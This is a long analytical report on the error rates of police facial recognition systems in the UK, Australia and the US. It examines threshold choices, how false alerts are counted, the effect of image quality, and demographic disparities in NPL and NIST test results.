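NPL still called the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because of how it defined the term. A system passes if NPL finds no significant difference between groups, or if the difference is too small to matter in practice, which NPL judged against a rate of 1 false alert in 1,000. At a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, the software fails because the false alert rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375. With a watchlist of 1,800, it passes at the same threshold, although the ratio between the false alert rates for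 Black and white women would be the same.

False alerts also depend on who is on the watchlist, because false matches usually occur between people of the same group. A third of NPL's filler images showed Black people, and false alerts for Black passers-by would probably rise or fall with the number of Black people on the list. Essex Police say they don't normally collect demographic data on their watchlists. They also overlook NPL's results at 50 and below when they say that neither study found the algorithm disproportionately misidentifying people.

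These details bear on the force's decision to stay at 55 although the Cambridge researchers had recommended a lower threshold. The police chief scientific adviser estimated that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people and raise false alarms by 0.23%. The 0.23% fits NPL's results only for the full list of 180,000. For a list of 2,000, which is about the Essex average, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people who walk past. The 1.7% comes from sunny footage, and the Southend replay suggests that the real gain could be larger. The case for a lower threshold is therefore stronger than the advice suggested, but if NPL's pattern holds, most of the extra false alerts would involve Black people.

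### Counting alerts

Police publish figures from real deployments much more often than they commission tests. These figures usually include the number of faces scanned, alerts and false alerts. They can't include the number of wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows those people were there.

The British Transport Police ran a six-month trial of live facial recognition in London stations. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology. That match was the only alert in 18 deployments, according to *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (Российская газета, 2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the Guardian's report.

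One false alert in half a million faces is nearly nine times better than the 1 in 57,000 that NPL calculated for Corsight with a small watchlist, but every alert in the trial was wrong. These results don't show whether the system could recognise a wanted person. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were there, or perhaps the software missed all of them. Fraser Sampson, a biometrics specialist quoted in the Russian article, pointed to the choice of place and time, the makeup of the watchlist and the likelihood that the people on it would be there. The force is extending the trial to the London Underground, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

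Western Australia Police finished a five-month trial at the end of October 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, which is the nine incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes that calculation.

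The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the 1.38 million people were not on the watchlist, and software can easily ignore them. Software that never raised an alert would be useless, yet its error rate by this measure would be zero. For an officer deciding whether to stop someone, the useful figure is nine divided by the number of alerts.

Bot Mutiny gives no total for alerts, but a rough estimate is possible. The alerts led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If these all involved different people, there were at least 278 correct alerts, and the nine false alerts were about 3% of the total. The true share of false alerts may be a little lower, because some alerts led to none of these outcomes. At the Perth Royal Show, for example, there were 15 alerts but only three arrests and seven "interactions" with sex offenders. Even at 2%, the chance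 that an alert is wrong is about 3,000 times the published error rate. The police commissioner said no one was arrested over the nine false alerts, but each led to an interaction with the person.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 of 1 |
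| Western Australia trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 2% to 3% (estimate) |
| Essex, to February 2026 | 2,586,230 | 4 | 1 in 647,000 | about 1% |
| Essex, after April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | none | 0 of 173 |

People have long argued over which of these two measures to use. In 2019 the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project's *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* reviewed the Metropolitan Police's early trials. The force had commissioned the review from researchers at the University of Essex, which is independent of Essex Police, and let them attend six deployments. Only eight of 42 matches were correct, so 81% were wrong, and the force attacked the findings (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The share of wrong matches is far lower today, and better software probably explains much of the drop. But outsiders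 observed the early trials, whereas in the newer figures the police themselves decide which alerts were correct.

Essex Police's web page on live facial recognition defines a false positive alert as one where the operator, or an officer who speaks to the person, concludes that it is somebody else. The page lists 16 deployments, apparently from the spring of 2026, after the force had updated its software and restarted. They produced 145 alerts, and the force counted all of them as correct. Officers intervened in only 118 cases, and the page does not explain how anyone confirmed the person's identity in the other 27. If nobody spoke to them, those alerts count as correct because an operator thought that two pictures looked alike. One deployment lists no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, so officers seem to have wrongly stopped somebody without the force counting it as a software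 error.

Even the number of faces scanned can be unreliable. The same page reports four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces scanned". Jennings gives the same number of alerts and deployments but 2,586,230 faces, which changes the rate from one false alert per 27,000 faces to one per 647,000. The larger total is more plausible, since the 16 listed deployments alone scanned about 281,000. The page also equates a false alert likelihood of under 0.2%, or one in 500, with a rate below 1 in 57,000. The force appears to have combined NPL's rate for a watchlist of 180,000 with its calculated rate for a list of 1,800.

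The force deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and the video within 31 days unless it has a reason to keep it, so nobody can repeat the Southend replay for most past deployments.

### When there are no errors

Essex Police have recorded no false matches since they resumed live facial recognition in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which draws on a company announcement. The cameras scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and produced 173 alerts. That is a good result, but the error rate may still be above zero, since a system that makes one mistake per million faces will usually scan 353,000 without one.

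Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To see why, suppose that the error rate is p. The chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

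$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For the 353,000 faces in Essex, the limit is about 1 in 118,000. The limit for the 173 alerts is much looser. Up to 1.7% of alerts, or about one in 58, could be wrong and the force could still have recorded no errors. The rule also assumes that the police would have noticed any error, so it doesn't apply to alerts that nobody followed up.

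The rule assumes independent trials, and NPL's passes may not be independent. At a threshold of 63, NPL had no false alerts in 3,988 passes, which gives a limit of about 1 in 1,300 for its large watchlist if each pass counts as a trial. But those passes came from only 401 people, and someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may set off an alert on walk after walk. NPL's results at 55 suggest this happens, since three people accounted for all seven false alerts. If each person counts as one trial, the limit is 3 in 401. Up to about one person in 134 could therefore resemble somebody on that list closely enough to set off false alerts at 63, and NPL's test would still have had a reasonable chance of producing none.

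## What poor images do to accuracy

The Corsight software recognised people on 89% of passes in one British test and about half in the other, probably because the images differed. Researchers can measure how much image quality affects accuracy by degrading good photographs by known amounts and searching with each version.

### Why the right person's score falls

A network learns to give similar templates to photographs of the same person, but only across the kinds of variation in its training photographs. Blur and low resolution remove the fine detail that distinguishes one face from another. A turned head hides one side of the face, and strong light from the side leaves half of it in shadow. Sunglasses alone lower the accuracy of a search, according to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024). Ageing changes the face, and NIST (2021) reports that misses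 increase with the time between two photographs. In each case, the template moves away from those of the person's good photographs, which lowers the similarity score.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, measured how poor images affect accuracy using MORPH, a research collection of mugshots. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and the older ones as the gallery. They blurred the probes in five steps and, separately, shrank them from 224 pixels across to 28. As the images got worse, the right person's score fell, while the closest stranger's score hardly changed. At 28 pixels, a stranger outscored the right person in more than 10% of searches for women. Three models showed the same pattern, although two were designed to cope with poor images.

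If police use a match threshold, the falling scores mostly cause misses. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 0.495 using good photographs, then searched with degraded ones. Their gallery held two photographs each of about 13,000 Black men. For comparison, they worked out the best threshold for each level of image quality.

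| Width of the face in the probe | Mated searches returning someone, fixed threshold | Best threshold for that quality | Mated searches returning someone, best threshold | Non-mated searches returning a stranger, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 99.8% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

The fixed threshold worked almost perfectly on good images but found almost nobody at 14 pixels, when the eyes are about five pixels apart. Lowering it recovered many of the misses but also caused false matches. Police could not use the best thresholds, because Pangelinan and colleagues calculated them by checking which probes showed people in the gallery, which is what a detective is trying to find out.

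### Do poor images cause false matches?

In *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026) found that poor images produced fewer false matches. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, which let them change one property of an image at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle or resolution. In each of 256 rounds, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and ran 167 searches, 83 of them for people in the gallery. They used an open ArcFace model and the threshold its developers recommend.

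Misses rose as the images got worse. Low resolution had by far the largest effect, and head angle had a small one. The study may understate the effect of angle, because the researchers left out faces that the software failed to rotate. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) was highest for images close to the original quality and generally fell as quality declined.

This result and that of Bhatta and colleagues seem to conflict because the two experiments counted different things. In Bhatta's, the right person was always in the gallery and the search always returned the top-ranked face, so a stranger came first whenever the right person's score fell below a stranger's. Cuellar and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to searches for people who were not in the gallery. Poor images lowered strangers' scores too, so fewer strangers passed. A police force with a strict threshold will therefore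 mostly get no answer from a poor probe image. A force that always takes the top 20 faces will still get 20, but the right person is less likely to be among them.

In the preprint of the experiment, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), the highest false positive rate was about 20 times lower than the highest miss rate, whereas in the published paper false positives are much more common than misses. The preprint appears to have counted errors among individual comparisons, while the published paper gives the FPIR, which counts whole searches. If a search makes 167 comparisons and wrongly matches one stranger, the first method gives an error rate of 0.6%, but the second counts the whole search as wrong. The researchers also changed the mix of people, from roughly that of the US population to equal numbers by race and sex.

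Searches returned strangers most often for Black people, particularly Black women, and in many cases least often for white men. As the images got worse, this gap narrowed, but the gaps in miss rates widened. White women had particularly high miss rates under blur and changed contrast, and Black men had relatively high rates in dark images. Low resolution affected Black and Asian people most. These groups are approximate because software assigned a race and sex to each artificial face.

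Synthetic faces also make the exact rates uncertain. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) applied the same degradations to real and synthetic faces and found that accuracy could differ substantially between them until the researchers adjusted the synthetic images to match. Cuellar and colleagues report no such adjustment, so their results are better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size.

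Even with a threshold, poor images can cause false matches if the gallery photographs are poor too. For *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021), Amazon researchers Deng, Xiong and colleagues spoiled a tenth of 10,000 faces with blur, low resolution, rotation or covering, and then grouped all the templates by similarity. The spoiled images formed a single cluster more than 100 times the size of any other, although the researchers had expected those of different people to stay apart. Two faces can therefore get a high score because both are unrecognisable. Custody photographs are usually clear enough to avoid this, but a watchlist made from CCTV stills or a gallery of pictures from social media may not be.

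### Images closer to police work

NIST's main one-to-many test used 26.6 million well-lit portraits of 12.3 million people. Grother and colleagues also tested 3.2 million webcam images, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million press and amateur photographs. None of these sets is surveillance video, which NIST evaluated separately.

The Federation of American Scientists compares two NIST results for the algorithm that was best at matching mugshots. It missed about one person in 500 when the probe was a mugshot, and about one in 30 when the probe came from a kiosk and the gallery held visa photographs. The federation calls this increase, which it puts at about 18 times, fairly typical. The gallery changed as well as the probe, so the kiosk camera may not account for the whole increase. But someone at a kiosk is close to the camera and usually facing it, so a frame from a shop's CCTV could be much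 worse.

Geradts took a commercial system that forensic laboratories use and tested it on synthetic people in simulated scenes. With the threshold set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons, the system missed 13% of genuine pairs in clear everyday scenes, 17% in CCTV stills and 44% in video. A police search of a large gallery would need a much stricter threshold, which would raise all three miss rates.

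Geradts also tested the system on SCface, a collection of real surveillance images of 130 people taken from 1.0, 2.6 and 4.2 metres. He scored its likelihood ratios on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worthless. The score was 0.018 overall and 0.070 at 4.2 metres, so the ratios were still useful at that distance. But the collection is small, and many shop and street cameras are further from the people they film.

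### No face, or the wrong face

The software can compare only the faces its detector finds. In Geradts's test, the commercial system's default setting ignored faces whose eyes were close together in the image. It found no face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV stills and video images containing small faces. Lowering the setting reduced this to 3.3%. Leaving such failures out of the results makes the system look more accurate, because the hardest images aren't counted. In a live search, the system produces no score or alert for a passer-by whose face it doesn't detect.

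Cuellar and colleagues set their software to produce a template even when the detector found no face. Their miss rates therefore include images that a police system might have rejected before running a search.

A detector can also find the wrong face. In 2021 NIST removed some images from its mugshot tests, including some profile views and faces on T-shirts, in tattoos and in photographs on the wall behind the person. This lowered the measured miss rate of every algorithm. A police operator is likely to notice if the software has picked a poster, unless the search runs automatically. Deng and Xiong's team point out that if the detector selects something that isn't a face, the recognition software will still match it to somebody unless a threshold or another check prevents it.

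### What police do to a probe

Before a search, an operator usually chooses a frame from the video and crops it. Small differences in the frame or crop change the template and therefore the match scores. Trying several versions also gives strangers more chances to match. If each version has a 2% chance of returning a stranger, the chance that at least one of five does is at most 10%, and will be lower because the versions resemble each other. An error rate measured on one search per person doesn't account for these repeated searches.

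If the detector can't find a face, an operator can often mark the eyes by hand, and the software uses those points to rotate and scale the face. When the eyes are five pixels apart, marking one eye a pixel too high tilts the face by about 11 degrees. Two careful operators could easily differ by that much and get different candidate lists.

Some edits change the face itself. Cuellar and colleagues, citing a Georgetown Law report, describe a police officer who pasted facial features from sharper pictures onto a poor image of a suspect before searching. The resulting template was partly based on other people's faces. The New York police rule forbids altering the face but lets operators correct brightness, which also changes the scores.

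A composite sketch contains no measurements of the suspect's face. The witness may remember the face wrongly, the artist may draw it differently from the description, and the network was trained on photographs, not drawings. A low score might reflect any of these problems, and a high score may mean only that someone in the gallery resembles the drawing. Nobody can fully repeat the process, because a second artist would draw a different face. None of the error rates in this section apply to sketches.

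Many face recognition networks expect an image of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total. If a face is only 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 in total, software has to fill in about 98% of the enlarged image. Ordinary enlargement spreads out or blends the existing pixels, which leaves the face blocky or blurred. AI sharpening adds eyelashes, skin texture and sharp edges that are typical of the faces in its training data. The result looks more reliable because it resembles a photograph, but many different faces would shrink to almost the same 196 pixels, and the software produces only one of them.

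Police may find it harder to be cautious about a sharpened face than a blurred one. A blurred probe tends to get low scores against everyone in a gallery of good photographs, so police can see that the search is weak. Sharpening could raise the scores without adding any information about who the person is. This is an inference from how the scores behave, since neither Cuellar's experiment nor Pangelinan's tested sharpened images. To repeat such a search, a second party would also need the sharpening software, its version and settings, and the original frame. Some of these programs use random numbers, so the same settings can produce a different face.

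### Should police refuse poor images?

Police often search with images they know are poor. Records obtained by Motherboard (2020) show that the Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" probe images in almost half of their 924 searches in 2019. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, recommended that police set minimum quality criteria for probes and consider how likely a search is to find a true match.

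The biometrics researcher Michael King, a co-author of both MORPH studies, has suggested that such a rule should depend on the crime. Rejecting poor probes in low-level cases may be necessary to prevent wrongful arrests, according to his slides (King, 2023). Allowing them in serious cases makes sense if a missed lead could leave a violent offender free. But a mistake also does more harm in those cases. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for a brutal assault he did not commit, after police searched with a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face.

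A strict rule against poor probes would exclude some that would have led police to the right person. Pangelinan and colleagues searched with ten models that differed only in their random starting values, and accepted a result only when all ten ranked the same person first. At 14 pixels, the models gave the same top result in 33% of mated searches, and it was almost always the right person. They also gave the same top result in 1.6% of non-mated searches, where any match is a stranger.

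If police ran 1,000 searches with such images and 500 of the people were in the gallery, the method would produce about 160 correct leads and 13 wrong ones. A rule against 14-pixel faces would then lose many good leads to avoid a few bad ones. If only 50 of the people were in the gallery, the method would produce about 16 correct leads and about as many wrong ones, and the rule would look much more sensible. The police don't know how many of the people they search for are in the gallery. These figures come from a gallery of 13,000 men, and Pangelinan and colleagues warn that agreement on the same stranger may be more common in a larger gallery.

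With a single model, the value of an image-quality rule depends on how the search returns candidates. A strict threshold already blocks most poor probes, so the rule would change little. The case for the rule is strongest where police review a fixed number of faces after every search, with no threshold, because it could then prevent many false leads.

If a gallery holds several photographs of each person, the ranks of the top match's other photographs can also help show whether the person in the probe is in the gallery. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) found about an 85% chance that they are when the probe is of mugshot quality and another photograph of the top match ranks second. That figure comes from the study's own mix of searches.

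A rule also needs a consistent way to measure quality. Bhatta and colleagues suggest using blur and face size, which software can estimate easily, and setting the limits separately for each agency's software and photographs. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, test programs that detect specific defects in face images.

Police could also use the poor image to look for leads but give less weight to any match. Geradts added the quality of both images to the calculation that turns a score into a likelihood ratio. For one open model on video, this cut the error in the ratios from 0.44 to 0.26, where 0 is perfect. Testers would need many surveillance images of people whose identities they know to calibrate such a system for real cases, but the Federation of American Scientists says no large collection of this kind exists.

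## Error rates by race, sex and age

The software that British police use to search the Police National Database makes many more false matches for some groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated the software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, for the Home Office in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false match 9.9% of the time for Black women and never for white men.

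### The test of the national search software

NPL reused the 401 participants and the roughly 180,000 custody images from its street tests, but searched with still photographs instead of video. Some were posed like custody photographs, and others were selfies, ordinary snapshots, or phone pictures like those officers take for an operator-initiated search. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, so the faces were much clearer than in most CCTV frames. NPL ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches.

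| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

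The group columns give the false positive identification rate (FPIR). At a threshold of 0.80, about 106 of the 3,914 non-mated searches wrongly returned a match. Based on the group rates, about 58 of those were searches for Black women, who made up 15% of the participants.

These averages hide large differences between subgroups. The 5.5% rate for Black people combines a very high rate for women with a rate close to zero for men. The rate was 1.5% for men overall but 5.3% for Asian men. NPL reported no separate results for the 24 participants of mixed or other ethnicity.

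The rate for Black women is uncertain because the test included only 60 of them. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for Black men, and NPL calculated that a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

The FPIR also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. This gap may reflect the ages of the people in the gallery rather than the software being better at distinguishing older faces. NPL gave its gallery roughly the same mix of ages as the Metropolitan Police's custody images, and three quarters of the people in it were 40 or younger, so an older person had fewer people of a similar age to be confused with. NIST, which compares pairs of people of the same age, generally finds more false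 matches among the old and the very young.

The software missed different people from those it falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.90, which produced no false positives, it found 98% of Asian participants, 91% of white participants and 87% of Black participants. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83%. At 0.80, it found about 99% of every ethnic group, so the gap in misses had almost disappeared, but the gap in false positives had become obvious.

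These gaps depend on the software as well as on the people being identified. Cognitec's software recognised Black men least often, whereas Corsight's recognised them most often in NPL's street test. The two tests used different images, but Corsight's result shows that facial recognition software does not always miss Black men more often than other groups.

### Why the disparity is easy to overlook

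Without a threshold, Cognitec's software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third the software could not process the photograph. With only three failures, no group could do noticeably worse than another.

A police force that tested the software by searching for people it knew to be in the database would therefore conclude that it worked equally well for everyone. The disparity appears only when the person is not in the database and a threshold decides whether the search returns anyone. When an operator rejects a wrong candidate in a real investigation, the result looks like an ordinary failed search, and nobody counts how many of these errors occur in each group.

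The Home Office's *Summary* of the test describes the disparity as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". These include any search for someone the police have never photographed, and such searches are not rare.

The *Summary* doesn't give the threshold that police use either, but it reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of mated searches at the operational setting. In NPL's results, that rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher at lower thresholds. If the Home Office was referring to the same photographs, police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or none. The FPIR for Black women would then be at least about 10% in NPL's gallery, and nearly 40% if the threshold were 0.75. The absence of false positives at 0.90 would have little bearing on police work.

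### Who ends up on the candidate list

A false match in a retrospective search usually harms the person in the gallery whose name the detective receives, not the person in the probe, whom the police still haven't identified. NPL found that most of these wrongly matched people belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the probe.

NPL also counted who was ranked first in non-mated searches, where the person searched for is not in the database. If the searches were spread evenly across the six groups, Black women would make up 20% of the top-ranked strangers and white men 13%. With a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% and white men 4%. The threshold reduced false matches for every group, but it removed a larger share of the white men than of the Black women.

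Police don't search for equal numbers of each group, so NPL recalculated the figures as if the searches had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. White men then made up 29% of the wrong people ranked first with scores above 0.70, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. As NPL concluded, the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than bias in the software does. But Black women were only about 1% of the people arrested, so their share of the wrong candidates was still about nine times their share of the searches.

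The change in the mix of people searched for also reduced the share of searches that returned a stranger from 34% to 13%. An average error rate therefore depends partly on whom the police search for.

NPL did not make a similar adjustment to the gallery, which held about 30,000 images of each group. The national database is about 100 times larger and almost certainly much less balanced. The balance of a gallery can greatly change the gap in errors between groups, as an example in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) shows. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. About 20% of searches for women and 0.8% of searches for men then return a false match. The false match rate is 100 times as high for women, but searches for women return a false match only 25 times as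 often, because the gallery holds fewer women.

The table below applies the same reasoning to the Police National Database to give a rough idea of what might happen there. It assumes that the database's 19 million images have the same demographic mix as the arrest figures NPL used, that people are falsely matched only with others in their own demographic group, and that false matches increase in proportion to the number of images.

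| Group | FPIR in NPL's test at 0.80 | Images in the national database, if it follows arrests | Multiple of the test gallery | Strangers returned per non-mated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 190,000 | 6 | about 0.6 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.6 million | 54 | about 0.2 |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 130,000 | 4 | about 0.1 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.4 million | 46 | about 2.4 |
| White women | 0.1% | 2.5 million | 84 | about 0.1 |
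| White men | 0% | 13 million | 440 | unknown |

On these assumptions, Asian men would have the most false candidates per search, not Black women. The figure for white men is unknown because NPL saw no false positives for them to scale up. A rate of one in 2,000, too low for the test to detect reliably, would become about 0.2 false candidates per search in the larger gallery.

These numbers are estimates, and they may be off because real probes are often poor, which lowers strangers' scores, and because the software may not search by making separate comparisons. But the table suggests that a test on a balanced gallery can get the order of the disparities wrong as well as their size. The Home Office could check this by running non-mated searches against the real database.

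### Relative and absolute gaps

The same results can support very different descriptions of the disparity. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes the absolute gap between two error rates (their difference) from the relative gap (their ratio). If software makes errors on 2% of men and 4% of women, the absolute gap is two percentage points and the relative gap is a factor of two. If a better version halves both rates, the absolute gap falls to one point but the relative gap stays the same.

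In NPL's test, the two measures moved in opposite directions as the threshold fell:

| Threshold | FPIR, Black | FPIR, white | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | about 140 times | 5.5 points |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 10 times | 21 points |
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 times | 39 points |
| None | 100% | 100% | none | none |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 made the relative gap about 30 times smaller and the absolute gap seven times larger. Both measures are legitimate, but the relative gap becomes unreliable when one of the rates is close to zero. The standard error of the white rate at 0.80 is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if the rate came from a single false match. With two false matches, the relative gap would have been about 70-fold, and the absolute gap would have stayed at about 5.5 percentage points.

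The absolute gap between groups' error rates better reflects how many people a system harms, while the relative gap better reflects how unevenly the harm falls. The federation argues that if software makes one mistake in a billion searches for one group and two for another, the difference may not matter. But a relative gap in easy conditions can be a warning, because the same ratio may persist in difficult conditions, where errors are common. Police may also use the software more as it improves, so total errors could rise even as the error rate falls.

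### NIST's larger tests

NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in 2019, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to its announcement. It has since repeated the measurements on newer algorithms. The most widely quoted figures come from its one-to-one test, in which the software compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about three in 100,000 of these comparisons produce a false match overall, then looks at how the false matches are spread between groups.

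The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results as they stood in March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate for people born in West Africa was on average about 23 times the rate for those born in Eastern Europe. It was about 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The gaps were largest when these characteristics were combined. The top algorithm falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference before rounding. The differences in missed matches were much smaller.

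One-to-one results apply to police searches only if the search software makes separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST also runs a one-to-many test. According to its explanation, updated in December 2025, NIST searches a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of 350,000 people, using 858,000 visa-style portraits as probes. It sets the threshold so that one in 500 searches for women from Eastern Europe who are not in the gallery returns someone else's photograph, and uses the same threshold for everyone else.

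The gaps vary widely between algorithms. With one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than about three times as high. In a third set of results, one in 16 searches for East Asian women returned a stranger, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. False matches between people from different groups were generally at most a tenth as common as those within a group.

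The gallery's makeup accounts for part of these gaps. It contains about 94,000 East Asian women but fewer than 11,000 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman has many more chances to find a lookalike. NIST adjusts for this by dividing each group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery to estimate the underlying false match rate. After this adjustment, the rate for West African women was about four times the rate for European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

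A figure such as "23 times" is therefore a poor guide to the product a police force uses. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose algorithm is due to replace Cognitec's, has announced top results in NIST's one-to-many test, including on how evenly its false positives are spread. Those results are more relevant than an average across vendors, but they don't give the error rates for the gallery and threshold that British police will use.

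### Objections to NIST's figures

NIST has no record of the ethnicity of the people in its photographs, so it uses their country of birth instead. To make this more reliable, it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, such as Poland, Nigeria and Japan. But many Black people in London or Detroit have ancestors from several parts of the world, and their error rates could differ from those of people born in Nigeria. The country groups also don't provide error rates for people of mixed ancestry.

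Photographs from different countries may also have been taken with different cameras and lighting. The Federation of American Scientists adds that if clerical errors are more common in some countries, they can be mistaken for software errors. For example, if the records list one woman under two names, a correct match between her photographs counts as a false match.

Clerical errors are unlikely to explain the largest one-to-one gaps. For them to produce a false match rate of one in 50 among older West African women, about one in 50 pairs of supposedly different women would have to show the same woman twice. In a one-to-many search, however, a few such errors could matter a great deal. Suppose 2% of the women in one group who are recorded as absent from the gallery are in it under another name. An accurate algorithm will find them, so the group's measured FPIR will be at least 2%, ten times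 the rate NIST allows for Eastern European women.

All the algorithms search the same photographs with the same labels, though. If the error rates of one accurate algorithm differ between groups by at most a factor of three, clerical errors can't explain much more than a threefold gap in the others. Differences in cameras are harder to rule out, because some algorithms may be more sensitive to them.

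NPL's test avoids most of these problems because its participants stated their own ethnicity and the organisers photographed them with the same cameras. Its weakness is that it had too few participants, which is not a problem for NIST. Both tests found more false positives among Black and Asian women than among white women, and it is unlikely that clerical errors in NIST's data and chance in NPL's produced the same pattern.

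Critics have also argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent police work. NIST replies that good photographs are enough to reveal large differences in false positives, and that poor ones may widen or narrow those differences depending on the algorithm. If the pattern Cuellar and colleagues found with artificial faces holds for real ones, good photographs overstate the gap in false positives and understate the gap in misses.

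Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, made the most direct challenge to the size of the gap when he told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is about 1.5 times. He gave this estimate without published data that others could check. It could still be consistent with NIST's figures, because the relative gap depends on the threshold. In NPL's results, the gap for the same software ranged from about 140 times at a strict threshold to zero with no threshold, when every search for someone not in the gallery returns strangers. An estimate from practice would need to state the threshold, the gallery and how the company learned which matches were false.

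### Ten false alerts in London

Live search produces so few false alerts that it is difficult to say whether they vary by race, sex or age. The Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, the period covered by the force's annual report. The accompanying press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports ten false alerts. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for less than five minutes each, did not stop the other four, and arrested none of the ten.

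The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) called it disturbing that 80% of the innocent people flagged were Black.

About 13.5% of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census. If each false alert had a 13.5% chance of involving a Black person, eight or more out of ten would do so only about four times in a million. The imbalance is therefore highly statistically significant compared with London's population, even with only ten cases.

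But the people who walk past the cameras are not a random sample of Londoners. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, found that the force uses live search more in areas with above-average Black, Asian and mixed populations for the city. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using it. On this question, though, the finding helps the force, because more Black passers-by would mean more false alerts for Black people even if the software had the same false alert rate for every group.

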